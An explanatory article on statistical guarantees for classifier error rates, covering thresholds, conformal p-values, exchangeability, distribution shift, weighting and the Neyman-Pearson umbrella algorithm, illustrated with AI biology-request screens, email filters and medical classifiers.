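# False-alarm guarantees for learned classifiers and the reuse of calibration data

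## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into legitimate and fraudulent. A learned classifier takes its rule from labelled examples instead of from a programmer. When one kind of mistake is serious, the people who deploy the classifier often want to limit how often it happens, for instance by ensuring that at most 1 percent of legitimate emails are quarantined. Statistical methods can provably guarantee such a limit. The proofs assume nothing about how the classifier works inside and very little about the data, but they require the developer to set the classifier's cut-off using cases that it treats no differently from the ones it will classify later. This condition is easy to break because labelled cases are scarce and always have other uses.

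AI companies use classifiers to screen requests to their models for dangerous biology. The classifier flags some requests and passes the rest to the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one that sends flagged requests to a less capable model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents routine and harmful biology tasks, found that in most set-ups the provider's filter blocked more tasks than the model declined.

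The two classes can look much alike. In that benchmark, one pair of tasks asks how to produce a toxin and how to produce an antitoxin, and both call for similar cloning instructions. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a request that Anthropic's classifiers flagged in May 2026, which asked for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Real screens must also handle dual-use research, which serves both medicine and weapons. The example here assumes that every request is either harmful or harmless and that an expert can say which.

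### From a score to a decision

The classifier gives each request $x$ a score $f(x)$, and a higher score means that the request is more likely to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold $c$, and the system flags every request with $f(x) > c$. Most popular classifiers have this form, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016) point out in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*.

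The score does not have to be a probability, because only the order of the scores matters. If the developer doubles every score and the threshold, the system flags the same requests. A random forest, for example, is a collection of decision trees that each vote on a case, and the share of votes for "harmful" can be used as the score.

Some classifiers give coarse scores, which limits where a threshold can usefully go. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared how three language models detected phishing and spam in a collection of 39,935 emails. BERT, a small model they had trained for the task, produced 1,176 distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4, which they simply asked for a probability, produced 11, and GPT-4o produced 10. With 11 scores, a threshold can divide the emails in only 12 ways.

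### Two error rates, each on its own class

A false alarm is a harmless request that the classifier flags. A false accept is a harmful request that it passes. Each has a rate, and each rate is a share of one class only:

- false-alarm rate = $P(f(X) > c \mid \text{harmless})$, a share of harmless requests;
- false-accept rate = $P(f(X) \le c \mid \text{harmful})$, a share of harmful requests.

Many papers report recall, the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, which is one minus the false-accept rate.

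If the names of the classes are swapped and the order of the scores is reversed, a false alarm becomes a false accept. Since the labels are arbitrary, Tong and colleagues call whichever error matters more the "type I error" and build their method to limit it. In their cancer example, the type I error is telling a patient with cancer that she is healthy, which most people would call a miss. The null class is the class whose error rate the method limits. It consists of the harmless requests when the method limits false alarms, and the harmful ones when it limits false accepts.

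Each error rate can be controlled using cases from only one class. To hold false alarms to 1 percent, the developer collects harmless requests that were not used to build the classifier, scores them, and sets the threshold high enough that only about one in a hundred lies above it. To hold false accepts to 1 percent, she does the same with harmful requests and sets the threshold low enough that only about one in a hundred lies at or below it. Bista and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds using 2,000 legitimate emails and no phishing emails. In practice, false accepts are much harder to control, because harmless requests are plentiful while harmful ones are rare and their senders may change tactics.

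Benchmarks for biological safeguards separate the classes in the same way. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one set of prompts that models should refuse when they come from the general public, and a second set of 144 harmless prompts on nearby topics that models should always answer.

Figures that combine the classes are much harder to interpret. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, can be high even when one of the error rates is also high. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) tests a classifier that decides whether network traffic claiming to come from AI agents is genuine. It was right on 89.2 percent of 352 held-out cases, but it accepted 31 of the 86 impostors, a false-accept rate of about 36 percent. Accuracy was still high because three quarters of the cases were genuine and the classifier rarely rejected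 those. If only a tenth of the cases had been impostors, the same two error rates would have given an accuracy of about 94 percent, even though the classifier would have been no better at detecting impostors.

Precision, the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, has a similar defect. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety documentation for the product of that name, describes a first-stage classifier that picks out conversations about biology for closer inspection. OpenAI chose its threshold to catch at least 95 percent of biology content, and reports a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, so about a quarter of what the classifier flagged was not biology. The false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from these two numbers alone, because it also depends on the share of traffic that is about biology. If that share were 10 percent, the false-alarm rate would be about 3.8 percent,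 and if it were 1 percent, the rate would be about 0.35 percent.

### What one threshold can limit

Raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms and add false accepts. How many false accepts it adds for a given reduction in false alarms depends on how much the scores of the two classes overlap. Tong and colleagues use an artificial example in which both error rates can be calculated exactly. Harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. At threshold $c$, the false-alarm rate is $1 - \Phi(c)$ and the false-accept rate is $\Phi(c - 2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$.

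A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and lets 36 percent of harmful requests through. To cut false alarms to 1 percent, the developer must raise the threshold to 2.326, which lets 63 percent through. If she instead wants at most 5 percent false accepts, she must lower the threshold to 0.355, and the classifier then flags 36 percent of harmless requests. No single threshold keeps both error rates at or below 5 percent. She could send every request that scores between 0.355 and 1.645 to a human reviewer, but that band would contain 31 percent of each class.

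With real classifiers nobody knows the two distributions, so a developer who sets a threshold to limit one error rate has to measure the other. Bista and colleagues show how much that other rate can vary. They set thresholds for five target rates and measured both errors on separate test emails. The target rate, written alpha, is the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate for the null class. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate, then the false-accept rate, in percent.

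| Target rate for false alarms | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 / 3.2 | 0.0 / 96.0 | 0.1 / 43.6 |
| 0.5% | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 27.1 | 0.1 / 43.6 |
| 1% | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 12.5 | 0.1 / 43.6 |
| 5% | 5.2 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 12.5 | 1.5 / 11.3 |
| 10% | 9.7 / 0.0 | 6.0 / 3.0 | 6.7 / 4.7 |

At a target of 1 percent, all three keep their false alarms below the limit, and they miss 0.5, 12.5 and 43.6 percent of the unwanted emails. BERT's false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent at a target of 5 percent is well within chance for a test on 3,911 legitimate emails. Meeting the limit on false alarms is no evidence that a classifier is good, because one that gave out scores at random could also meet the 1 percent target while passing about 99 percent of harmful requests. Bista and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover recall, and that they would reject the GPT-4o version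 at the 1 percent target.

Both error rates can fall together if the classifier improves. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's benchmark, tested 52 models and concluded that a model can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless biology questions. This is consistent with the trade-off, which applies when a developer can only move the threshold on a fixed set of scores. Anthropic faced that trade-off when it launched its model Fable 5, and it blocked almost all biology requests because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Later it rewrote the rules that define what its classifier should catch, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says that in its tests the switches to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent, and that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

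### Rates and counts

That 85 percent is the fall in all flagged requests, whether correctly or wrongly flagged, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The difference between a rate and a count matters most when nearly all traffic is harmless. If the screen handles 50,000 requests a day and 1 percent of them are harmful, it flags about 500 harmless requests a day at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and about 750 at 1.5 percent. Bista and colleagues give the same figures for a security team that reads 50,000 emails, and note that a test with equal numbers of both classes would hide the half-point difference.

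That day's traffic contains only 500 harmful requests. Even if the classifier caught every one, half of all flags would be false alarms. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, about ten flags in eleven would be false alarms with the same error rates.

This is why operators aim for very low rates. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's paper on screens for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, reports that the new system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries in one month of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the earlier system. On 50,000 harmless requests a day, that would mean 25 wrongful refusals instead of 190. For false accepts, the count can matter more than the rate because a single harmful request may be enough to cause serious harm. A false-accept rate of 5 percent would let through 25 of the 500 harmful requests each day.

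### Two meanings of "calibration"

Engineers use the word "calibration" for two tasks. One is setting a threshold so that an error rate stays below a target. The other is making predicted probabilities accurate, so that of all the requests the classifier gives a 0.2 probability of being harmful, one in five is harmful.

A classifier can give accurate probabilities without separating harmful requests from harmless ones. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, a classifier that gave every request a probability of 0.01 would have perfectly accurate probabilities but be useless as a screen. The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the traffic, unlike the false-alarm rate.

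Temperature scaling and isotonic regression are two common ways to correct a classifier's probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. Neither can rank a lower-scoring request above a higher-scoring one. Bista and colleagues applied both to Claude's scores and chose thresholds on their validation emails for a target of 1 percent. The false-alarm rate was 4.0 percent each time, the same as with the untouched scores, because there were only 11 distinct scores and the threshold fell in the same gap between scores in all three cases. When they set the threshold by rank on the 2,000 legitimate calibration emails, the rate was 0.8 percent.

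The validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, and a sample of that size would hardly ever show a false-alarm rate of 1 percent if the true rate were 4 percent. The fourfold overshoot is therefore probably due mostly to the treatment of tied scores or some difference between the sets. With BERT's finer scores, the validation threshold gave a rate of 0.8 percent, within the target.

In conformal prediction, the family of methods that sets thresholds from the rank of a new score among earlier ones, "calibration" means setting the threshold without changing the scores.

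### Four sets of data and their jobs

A developer who wants a guaranteed error rate divides her labelled cases into four sets. She trains the classifier on the training set and uses the validation set to choose the model, its settings and the wording of any prompt. She then freezes the classifier and sets the threshold using the calibration set, which contains cases from the null class. Finally, she checks the finished system on the test set, which needs cases from both classes because the threshold limits only one of the two error rates.

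Bista and colleagues used 26,202 emails for training, 3,742 for validation, 2,000 for calibration and 7,991 for testing. They insist on training, validating and freezing the classifier, in that order, before calibrating it on separate legitimate cases and only then deploying it.

For the biology screen, such a division uses up scarce data. Experts have to label the requests, there are few hard cases near the boundary, and the classifier learns nothing from 2,000 requests reserved for setting a threshold. So developers have good reason to use one set for two purposes. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* has a mild instance of this. Its final model was the better of two on the held-out cases, and the paper reports that model's results on the same cases, warning that they are "mildly optimistic". The two models were so close that the choice hardly mattered. The problem could be worse if a developer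 set a threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate using requests that the classifier had already trained on, or that she had used to pick the best of a hundred versions. The documentation would still give the rate as 1 percent, but the real rate could be higher.

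## Why a held-out calibration set gives a guarantee

Suppose a developer has frozen her classifier and scored 99 harmless requests that played no part in building it. If a new harmless request differs from those 99 only in having arrived last, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 5 percent chance of being among the five highest, however good or bad the classifier is. The guarantee formalizes this argument, and it fails when something else distinguishes the new request from the other 99.

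### Exchangeability

Random variables are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same when their order changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write this as

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \stackrel{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma,$$

where $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". Seeing requests A, B and C in that order must be exactly as probable as seeing C, A and B.

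Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its draws, which doesn't depend on their order. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, because exchangeable draws need not be independent. In a shuffled deck, every order of the 52 cards is equally likely, so the cards are exchangeable. They are not independent, because if the first card is an ace, the chance that the second is also an ace falls from 4 in 52 to 3 in 51.

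Randomly splitting a fixed pool of labelled requests into a calibration set and a test set makes the requests exchangeable, wherever the pool came from. The test results should then agree with the guarantee, apart from chance. But the random split does not ensure that next month's requests will resemble the pool.

A time trend breaks exchangeability. If harmless requests become more technical each month and their scores drift upwards, the newest request is more likely than any earlier one to have the highest score. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If a threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent when the mean is 0, the rate increases to 12.6 percent when the mean rises to 0.5.

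A less obvious problem arises when several calibration requests come from the same user. Suppose the 99 calibration requests come from nine users, eleven from each, and each user's requests all get nearly the same score. The next request comes from a tenth user. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, the developer sets her threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score. The eleven highest scores all belong to one user, so the new request exceeds the threshold whenever the tenth user is the highest-scoring of the ten. This happens one time in ten, so the false-alarm rate is about 10 percent, twice the target.

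The users in this example are exchangeable, but the requests are not, because the calibration set has several requests from each of its users and none from the user who sent the new one. Taking one request from each user would solve that problem but leave only nine scores, too few for a 5 percent target. A random test could also hide the fault. If the developer had shuffled 100 requests, ten from each of ten users, and held one back as the "new" request, the rate would have been 5 percent, because the calibration set would usually have included other requests from the same user. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) describe a related problem with surgical videos in *When accuracy hides risk*. Videos from one medical centre, or rated by the same experts, are not independent, so tests that assume independence overstate how certain the results are.

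### The rank of a new score

Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the scores of the calibration requests, all harmless, and let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of a new request. The conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n + 1},$$

which is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score, divided by $n + 1$. A small value means that few harmless requests scored that high. The system flags the request when $p \le \alpha$.

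With $n = 99$ and a target of 5 percent, the system flags a request when at most four calibration scores are at least as high as the request's score, since $(1 + 4)/100 = 0.05$. This means the request's score must exceed the fifth-highest calibration score. The developer can therefore sort the calibration scores once and use the fifth-highest as her threshold, without calculating p-values. In general, the threshold is the $m$-th highest calibration score, where $m$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.

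To prove that this limits false alarms, suppose the new request is harmless and its score is exchangeable with the other $n$. The new score is at least as high as itself, so the numerator of $p$ is the number of scores among all $n + 1$ that are at least as high as the new one. Every other case has a count of the same kind:

$$N_j = \#\{i \le n+1 : S_i \ge S_j\}.$$

The system flags the new request when $N_{n+1} \le m$.

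At most $m$ of the $n + 1$ cases can have a count of $m$ or less. All the cases with such a count score at least as high as the lowest-scoring case among them, so that case's count includes them all. Its count is at most $m$, so there are at most $m$ such cases.

Because the scores are exchangeable, every case is equally likely to be in the collection. The $n + 1$ probabilities add up to the expected size of the collection, which is at most $m$, so each is at most $m/(n+1) \le \alpha$. The new request is one of these cases, so the system flags it with probability at most $\alpha$. This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new requests, and the threshold from one particular set of 99 may give a higher or lower false-alarm rate.

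The "1 +" in the formula counts the new request itself, and it matters most when the calibration set is small. With 20 calibration requests, a developer who left it out would flag a new request if at most one calibration score was as high, because one in twenty is 5 percent. The new request would then be flagged whenever its score was among the top two of 21, which happens 9.5 percent of the time. With the correction, it is flagged only if its score is higher than all 20 calibration scores, which happens 4.8 percent of the time.

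The p-value is always at least $1/(n+1)$, so each target rate requires a minimum number of calibration cases: 19 for 5 percent, 99 for 1 percent, and 1,999 for 0.05 percent, the share of harmless queries that Anthropic's newer classifiers refused in real traffic. With fewer cases, the rule never flags anything. To limit false accepts instead, the developer counts the harmful calibration requests that score at least as low as the new one. With fewer than 19 harmful requests, the rule must flag everything to guarantee a false-accept rate of 5 percent.

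If no two scores are equal, the false-alarm rate is exactly $m/(n+1)$, or 5 percent in the example, and ties can only lower it. Suppose ten of the 99 calibration requests share the highest score the classifier ever gives. A new request with that score has a p-value of $11/100$, so the system flags neither that request nor any with a lower score. If the developer had counted only strictly higher scores, the p-value would have been $1/100$, and the system would have flagged every request with the top score, or roughly a tenth of harmless traffic.

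Bista and colleagues' Claude-based email filter gives 11 distinct scores. When they raised the target false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent, the actual rate stayed at 0.8 percent, probably because of ties. A developer can achieve the exact target rate by breaking ties at random, but two identical requests may then get different decisions.

### Three premises

The proof has three premises:

1. The calibration cases and the future cases of the null class are exchangeable.
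2. The scoring rule treats calibration cases and future cases alike.
3. The threshold depends on the calibration data only through the ranks of the scores, and the developer fixes the rank in advance.

When the developer wants to limit false alarms, the first premise concerns only harmless requests. The harmful requests and their share of the traffic can therefore change in any way without affecting the guarantee. For the same reason, the guarantee does not protect against people who learn to lower the scores of their harmful requests.

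The third premise fails if the developer adjusts the calibration set after seeing the scores. Suppose she inspects the five highest-scoring of her 99 requests and drops two harmless ones because they seem unusual. She now has 97 scores, and the formula puts the threshold at the fourth-highest, which was originally the sixth-highest. The false-alarm rate is therefore 6 percent instead of 5. She can safely raise the threshold afterwards, because that can only reduce false alarms.

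The second premise is easy to overlook because exchangeable requests do not necessarily have exchangeable scores. Suppose the 99 calibration requests and the new one are independent draws from the same traffic, so the requests are exchangeable. The developer scored the calibration requests as single messages, but the live system scores each request together with the conversation before it. If the longer text tends to score higher, the new score is not exchangeable with the calibration scores, and the false-alarm rate could be far above 5 percent.

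If the same frozen function $f$ produces every score, so that $S_i = f(Z_i)$ for all $n + 1$ requests, then swapping two requests just swaps their scores, and the scores inherit exchangeability from the requests. This fails if $f$ depends on the calibration requests but not on the new one, because swapping the new request with a calibration request then changes $f$ as well. Training on the calibration set creates this dependence, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the model will probably overfit the cases it trained on, so their scores are not comparable with a new case's. The scores would still be exchangeable if the classifier had trained on all 100 requests, including the new one, in a way that ignored their order, so the proof does not require the calibration requests to be unseen.

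Holding the calibration set out of training is the simplest way to satisfy the second premise, but it does nothing to ensure the first.

### When future cases differ from calibration cases

A simple bound shows how much damage a change in the data can do. Suppose the scores of harmless requests come from a distribution $P$ during calibration and from another distribution $Q$ after deployment. The total-variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

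$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. "The score is above $c$" is one such event, so for any threshold $c$,

$$Q(S > c) \le P(S > c) + d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

If the new request is independent of the calibration set, this holds for whatever threshold that set produced. Averaging over calibration sets then gives

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha + d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

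The bound can be loose. When the mean of the normal scores drifts from 0 to 0.5, the distance is 19.7 percentage points, so the bound is 24.7 percent, but the actual false-alarm rate is 12.6 percent. A shift can also lower the rate.

But some shifts come close to the bound. Suppose the target is 0.1 percent, and one in a hundred harmless requests starts to come from new laboratory software whose wording always scores above the threshold. The distance is at most one percentage point, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 1.1 percent, eleven times the target. Very low targets are fragile because a change too small to notice in the traffic as a whole can be much larger than the target.

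A developer cannot calculate the distance from her calibration set alone. She would need a representative sample of harmless requests from live traffic, which is hard to get if reviewers label only what the system has flagged.

### Evidence from new groups and new sites

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, separated the effect of real shifts from the effect of the calibration method by splitting the same data in two ways. Their classifiers accept some inputs and abstain on the rest. The thresholds come with a guarantee that, with at least 90 percent probability over the draw of the calibration set, the share of errors among accepted inputs will stay below a limit. In the first split, they mixed all groups at random into the calibration and test sets. In the second, they calibrated on some groups and tested on the others.

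The experiments used artificial data with six groups, recordings of seven types of machine, and images from seven AI generators mixed with real photographs. The table gives the share of trials in which the test error exceeded the limit.

| Data | Limit on errors | Random division | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial groups | 5–20% | at most 1% | 9–30% |
| Machine sounds (three of four scorers) | 40% | 0–2% | 18–26% |
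| AI-generated images | 10–20% | 0% | 2–6% |

The random division stayed well within the 10 percent allowance on all three kinds of data. Testing on unseen groups exceeded it for most settings of the artificial data and for three of the four machine-sound scorers, but not for the images. Whether leaving out a group causes harm depends on which group is missing. For one of the machine-sound scorers, the limit failed in 63 percent of the trials that had valves among the unseen machines and in none of the others. Valves were the machines on which the scores were weakest.

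These figures do not carry over directly to false-alarm rates, because the share of errors among accepted inputs, like precision, depends on how common each class is. In the artificial groups, the share of error events varied from 5 to 45 percent. The scores also differed between those groups, which would affect false-alarm rates too.

As a cautious remedy, Zhou and Wang set a separate threshold on each calibration group and used the strictest. On the artificial data, this cut one method's failures from 11–30 percent of trials to 0–7 percent. But with the limit at 10 percent, the share of inputs the system accepted fell from 62 percent to 2 percent. The remedy also gives no guarantee for a group that is harder than any in the calibration set.

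A change of site can do much more damage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports on five classifiers trained to detect chronic kidney disease using records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and calibrated on 60 patients. Each classifier gives a conformal set, which may contain one diagnosis, both or neither. The target coverage, the share of patients whose set contains the true diagnosis, was 90 percent. On 61 other patients from Vellore, coverage was between 80 and 98 percent. With so few patients, the one model that reached only 80 percent could have missed the target by chance. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, coverage was between 21 and 25 percent.

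Eniolade calls the Boston data a stress test rather than a formal external validation, and the shift was extreme. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The disease was present in 62.5 percent of the Indian patients but 23.7 percent of the Boston patients. The models ranked the Boston patients little better than chance, although they had ranked the Indian test patients perfectly.

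The logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one diagnosis and was right for 23.7 percent of them, the same as the share who had the disease. This would happen if it called everyone diseased, making every healthy patient a false alarm. A separate guarantee for each class would have removed the effect of the change in prevalence, but it would not have corrected for the missing inputs, which changed the scores within each class.

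The study by Xiang and colleagues shows that errors can exceed the target in cases where experts disagree, which is a different problem from the harm caused by new groups. Their system watches video of gallbladder operations and decides whether the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to start clipping. A false confirmation occurs when the system approves a view that a panel of three experts judged insufficient. They used standard conformal calibration with a target of 10 percent and left out each of 21 groups in turn, with groups defined by country or by equipment vendor. Among the videos in the left-out groups that one of the three experts had judged sufficient, two versions of the system gave false confirmations in about 21 percent of cases.

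The rate for these disputed videos was also 21 percent when no group was left out. The overall rate was about 10 percent, as promised, because the rate for clear-cut insufficient videos was only 6 percent with the main version. The guarantee limits the average rate over the null class, and errors are more common among its hardest members. On 300 new videos from 18 countries, the main version wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient videos (10.5 percent), including 8 of the 39 disputed ones.

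For the biology screen, the hard members of the null class are harmless requests that look dangerous, such as those from virologists. If a group sends 2 percent of harmless requests, the overall false-alarm rate can be 1 percent even if the rate for that group is 50 percent. The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases within the null class. In the surgical development data, 27 percent of insufficient videos were disputed. If half had been disputed, the same threshold would have given an overall false-alarm rate of about 13 percent, with no change in how the system scored either kind of video.

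### What weighting can repair

If the developer knows how the mix of harmless requests has changed, she can correct for it. Let $w(x)$ be the probability of request $x$ in future harmless traffic divided by its probability in the traffic that supplied the calibration set. The weighted p-value replaces each count of one with a weight:

$$p_w = \frac{w(X_{n+1}) + \sum_{i \le n} w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{w(X_{n+1}) + \sum_{i \le n} w(X_i)},$$

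where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the calibration requests are independent draws from the old traffic and the new request is an independent draw from the future traffic. Given the $n + 1$ requests without their order, the chance that any one of them is the newcomer is then proportional to its weight. The earlier proof still works if one adds up weights instead of counting cases, so flagging when $p_w \le \alpha$ limits false alarms to $\alpha$ in the new traffic.

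Suppose biologists sent a tenth of harmless traffic when the developer drew her calibration set, and nine of the set's 99 requests came from them. She now expects them to send half. Each request from a biologist gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and each other request gets $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56. When a biologist sends a new request, the weights add up to 100, including 5 for the new request. Its p-value is therefore at least 5 percent, and the system flags it only if it outscores all 99 calibration requests. If she expected biologists to send 60 percent of the traffic, the lowest possible p-value for their requests would be 6 percent, and the system could not flag them.

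Weighting therefore keeps the guarantee by relying heavily on a few cases. The equivalent number of unweighted cases is commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The 99 weighted requests in the example are equivalent to about 36 unweighted ones. Collecting more requests from biologists would be better if the developer could do so.

The correction also requires the right weights. If future traffic differs from the traffic the developer assumed, the total-variation bound applies again, now using the distance between the assumed and actual traffic. Weighting also can't make up for cases that are absent from the calibration set. If the set contained no requests from biologists, she could not learn how the classifier scores them by reweighting the other requests, just as Zhou and Wang could not have learned how their scorers would do on valves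 by reweighting recordings of other machines. Weighting is harder still for false accepts, because people who send harmful requests may adapt to the screen. The change in their requests then depends on the threshold, so the developer cannot know the right weights when she sets it.

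## What the guarantee promises about one deployed threshold

The average guarantee limits the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. She draws only one and may use the resulting threshold for a year. If her set contains too few high-scoring harmless requests, the threshold will be too low and will stay that way however many requests the system handles. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, observe that the average guarantee describes how the method performs across many researchers with different data sets, and that this may not satisfy any one of them.

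### How far the true rate can stray

Suppose harmless scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. For each calibration score $S_i$, let $U_i$ be the share of harmless traffic that scores higher, which is the false-alarm rate the developer would get by using $S_i$ as her threshold. A harmless request has a 1 percent chance of scoring in the top 1 percent of harmless traffic, a 2 percent chance of scoring in the top 2 percent, and so on, so each $U_i$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

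If she uses the $k$-th highest calibration score as her threshold, the true false-alarm rate $R$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers. It is at most $r$ exactly when at least $k$ of those numbers are at most $r$, so

$$P(R \le r) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} r^j (1-r)^{n-j}.$$

Differentiating this gives the density

$$\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\; r^{k-1}(1-r)^{n-k},$$

which is the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$. For an average guarantee, $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, so the mean is at most $\alpha$. Bates and colleagues credit this law to Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. It depends only on $n$ and $k$, so it is the same for a good classifier and a useless one.

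With 1,000 calibration requests and a target of 1 percent, $k$ is 10 and $R$ follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, with a mean of 0.999 percent and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The deployed threshold's false-alarm rate has about a 46 percent chance of exceeding the target. Usually the excess is small, but the rate has about a 7 percent chance of being above 1.5 percent. At 50,000 requests a day, nearly all harmless, a rate of 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent means about 90,000 extra false alarms a year.

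Tong and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. They drew 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 cases from the null class, and chose a threshold for each data set so that at most 5 percent of its null cases exceeded it. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5 percent. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

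The standard deviation of $R$, as a fraction of the target, is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so low targets need many more calibration cases for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 cases, a target of 10 percent is very unlikely to produce a true rate above 12 percent, but a target of 1 percent can still produce a rate above 1.5 percent. Under the Beta law, the chance of exceeding 1.5 percent in the second case is about 3 percent.

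Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated how many calibration cases a developer needs for the true false-alarm rate to be likely to be close to the target. For a target of 5 percent, she needs 1,806 cases for a 95 percent chance that the true rate is between 4 and 6 percent, and 7,278 for the same chance that it is between 4.5 and 5.5 percent.

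He also derived the exact distribution of the errors in a finite batch of future cases, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the batch. In the example with 1,000 calibration requests, the false-alarm rate on the next 1,000 harmless requests has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. Over a whole day's traffic, the standard deviation is about 0.32 points, almost all of which comes from the calibration set.

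### A threshold that holds with high confidence

A high-confidence guarantee requires that $P(R > \alpha) \le \delta$, where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With $\delta$ at 5 percent, at most one developer in twenty who followed the procedure would expect to deploy a threshold that exceeds the target. Tong and colleagues call their procedure for this the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, after the two statisticians who studied tests that limit one error while minimizing the other. It works with any classifier that produces scores:

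1. Divide the null-class cases at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half, together with all the cases from the other class.
3. Score the $n$ cases in the second half.
4. For each rank $k$, counting from the highest score, calculate the chance that the true error rate would exceed the target:

$$v(k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

5. Use the largest $k$ for which $v(k) \le \delta$, and set the threshold at the $k$-th highest score.

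The formula holds because the true rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if fewer than $k$ of the $n$ calibration cases fall in the top $\alpha$ of the null class, and the number that do follows a binomial distribution. Tied scores can make the chance of exceeding $\alpha$ smaller than $v(k)$, but not larger.

With 1,000 calibration requests, a target of 1 percent and $\delta$ at 5 percent, $v(5)$ is 2.9 percent and $v(6)$ is 6.6 percent, so the developer must use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. Her average false-alarm rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, but the screen misses more harmful requests. In the artificial example with normally distributed scores, the same drop raises the false-accept rate from 63 to 72 percent.

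More calibration data reduces this drawback. The table compares the two rules for a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent, with $\delta$ at 5 percent for the high-confidence rule.

| Calibration cases | Average rule: rank of threshold | Chance that true rate exceeds 1% | Chance that it exceeds 1.5% | High-confidence rule: rank of threshold | Its average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1st | 37% | 22% | none possible | – |
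| 299 | 3rd | 42% | 17% | 1st | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10th | 46% | 7% | 5th | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100th | 49% | under 0.01% | 84th | 0.84% |

Under the average rule, the chance of exceeding the target rises towards one half as the calibration set grows, but the excess gets smaller.

Tong and colleagues also tried splitting the data several times and letting the resulting classifiers vote. In their simulations, this kept the error under control and reduced the other error, but their proof covers only a single split. *HNPclassifier* (2026) describes software that extends the algorithm to ordered classes, such as grades of severity, and limits how often it assigns a case to too mild a class.

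The algorithm requires independent cases, so repeated requests from the same users undermine it as they do the average guarantee. If the 1,000 calibration requests consisted of 20 near-identical requests from each of 50 users, the threshold would effectively be the highest of 50 independent scores. The chance that the true false-alarm rate for new users exceeds 1 percent would then be about 60 percent, while the formula gives a chance of 2.9 percent.

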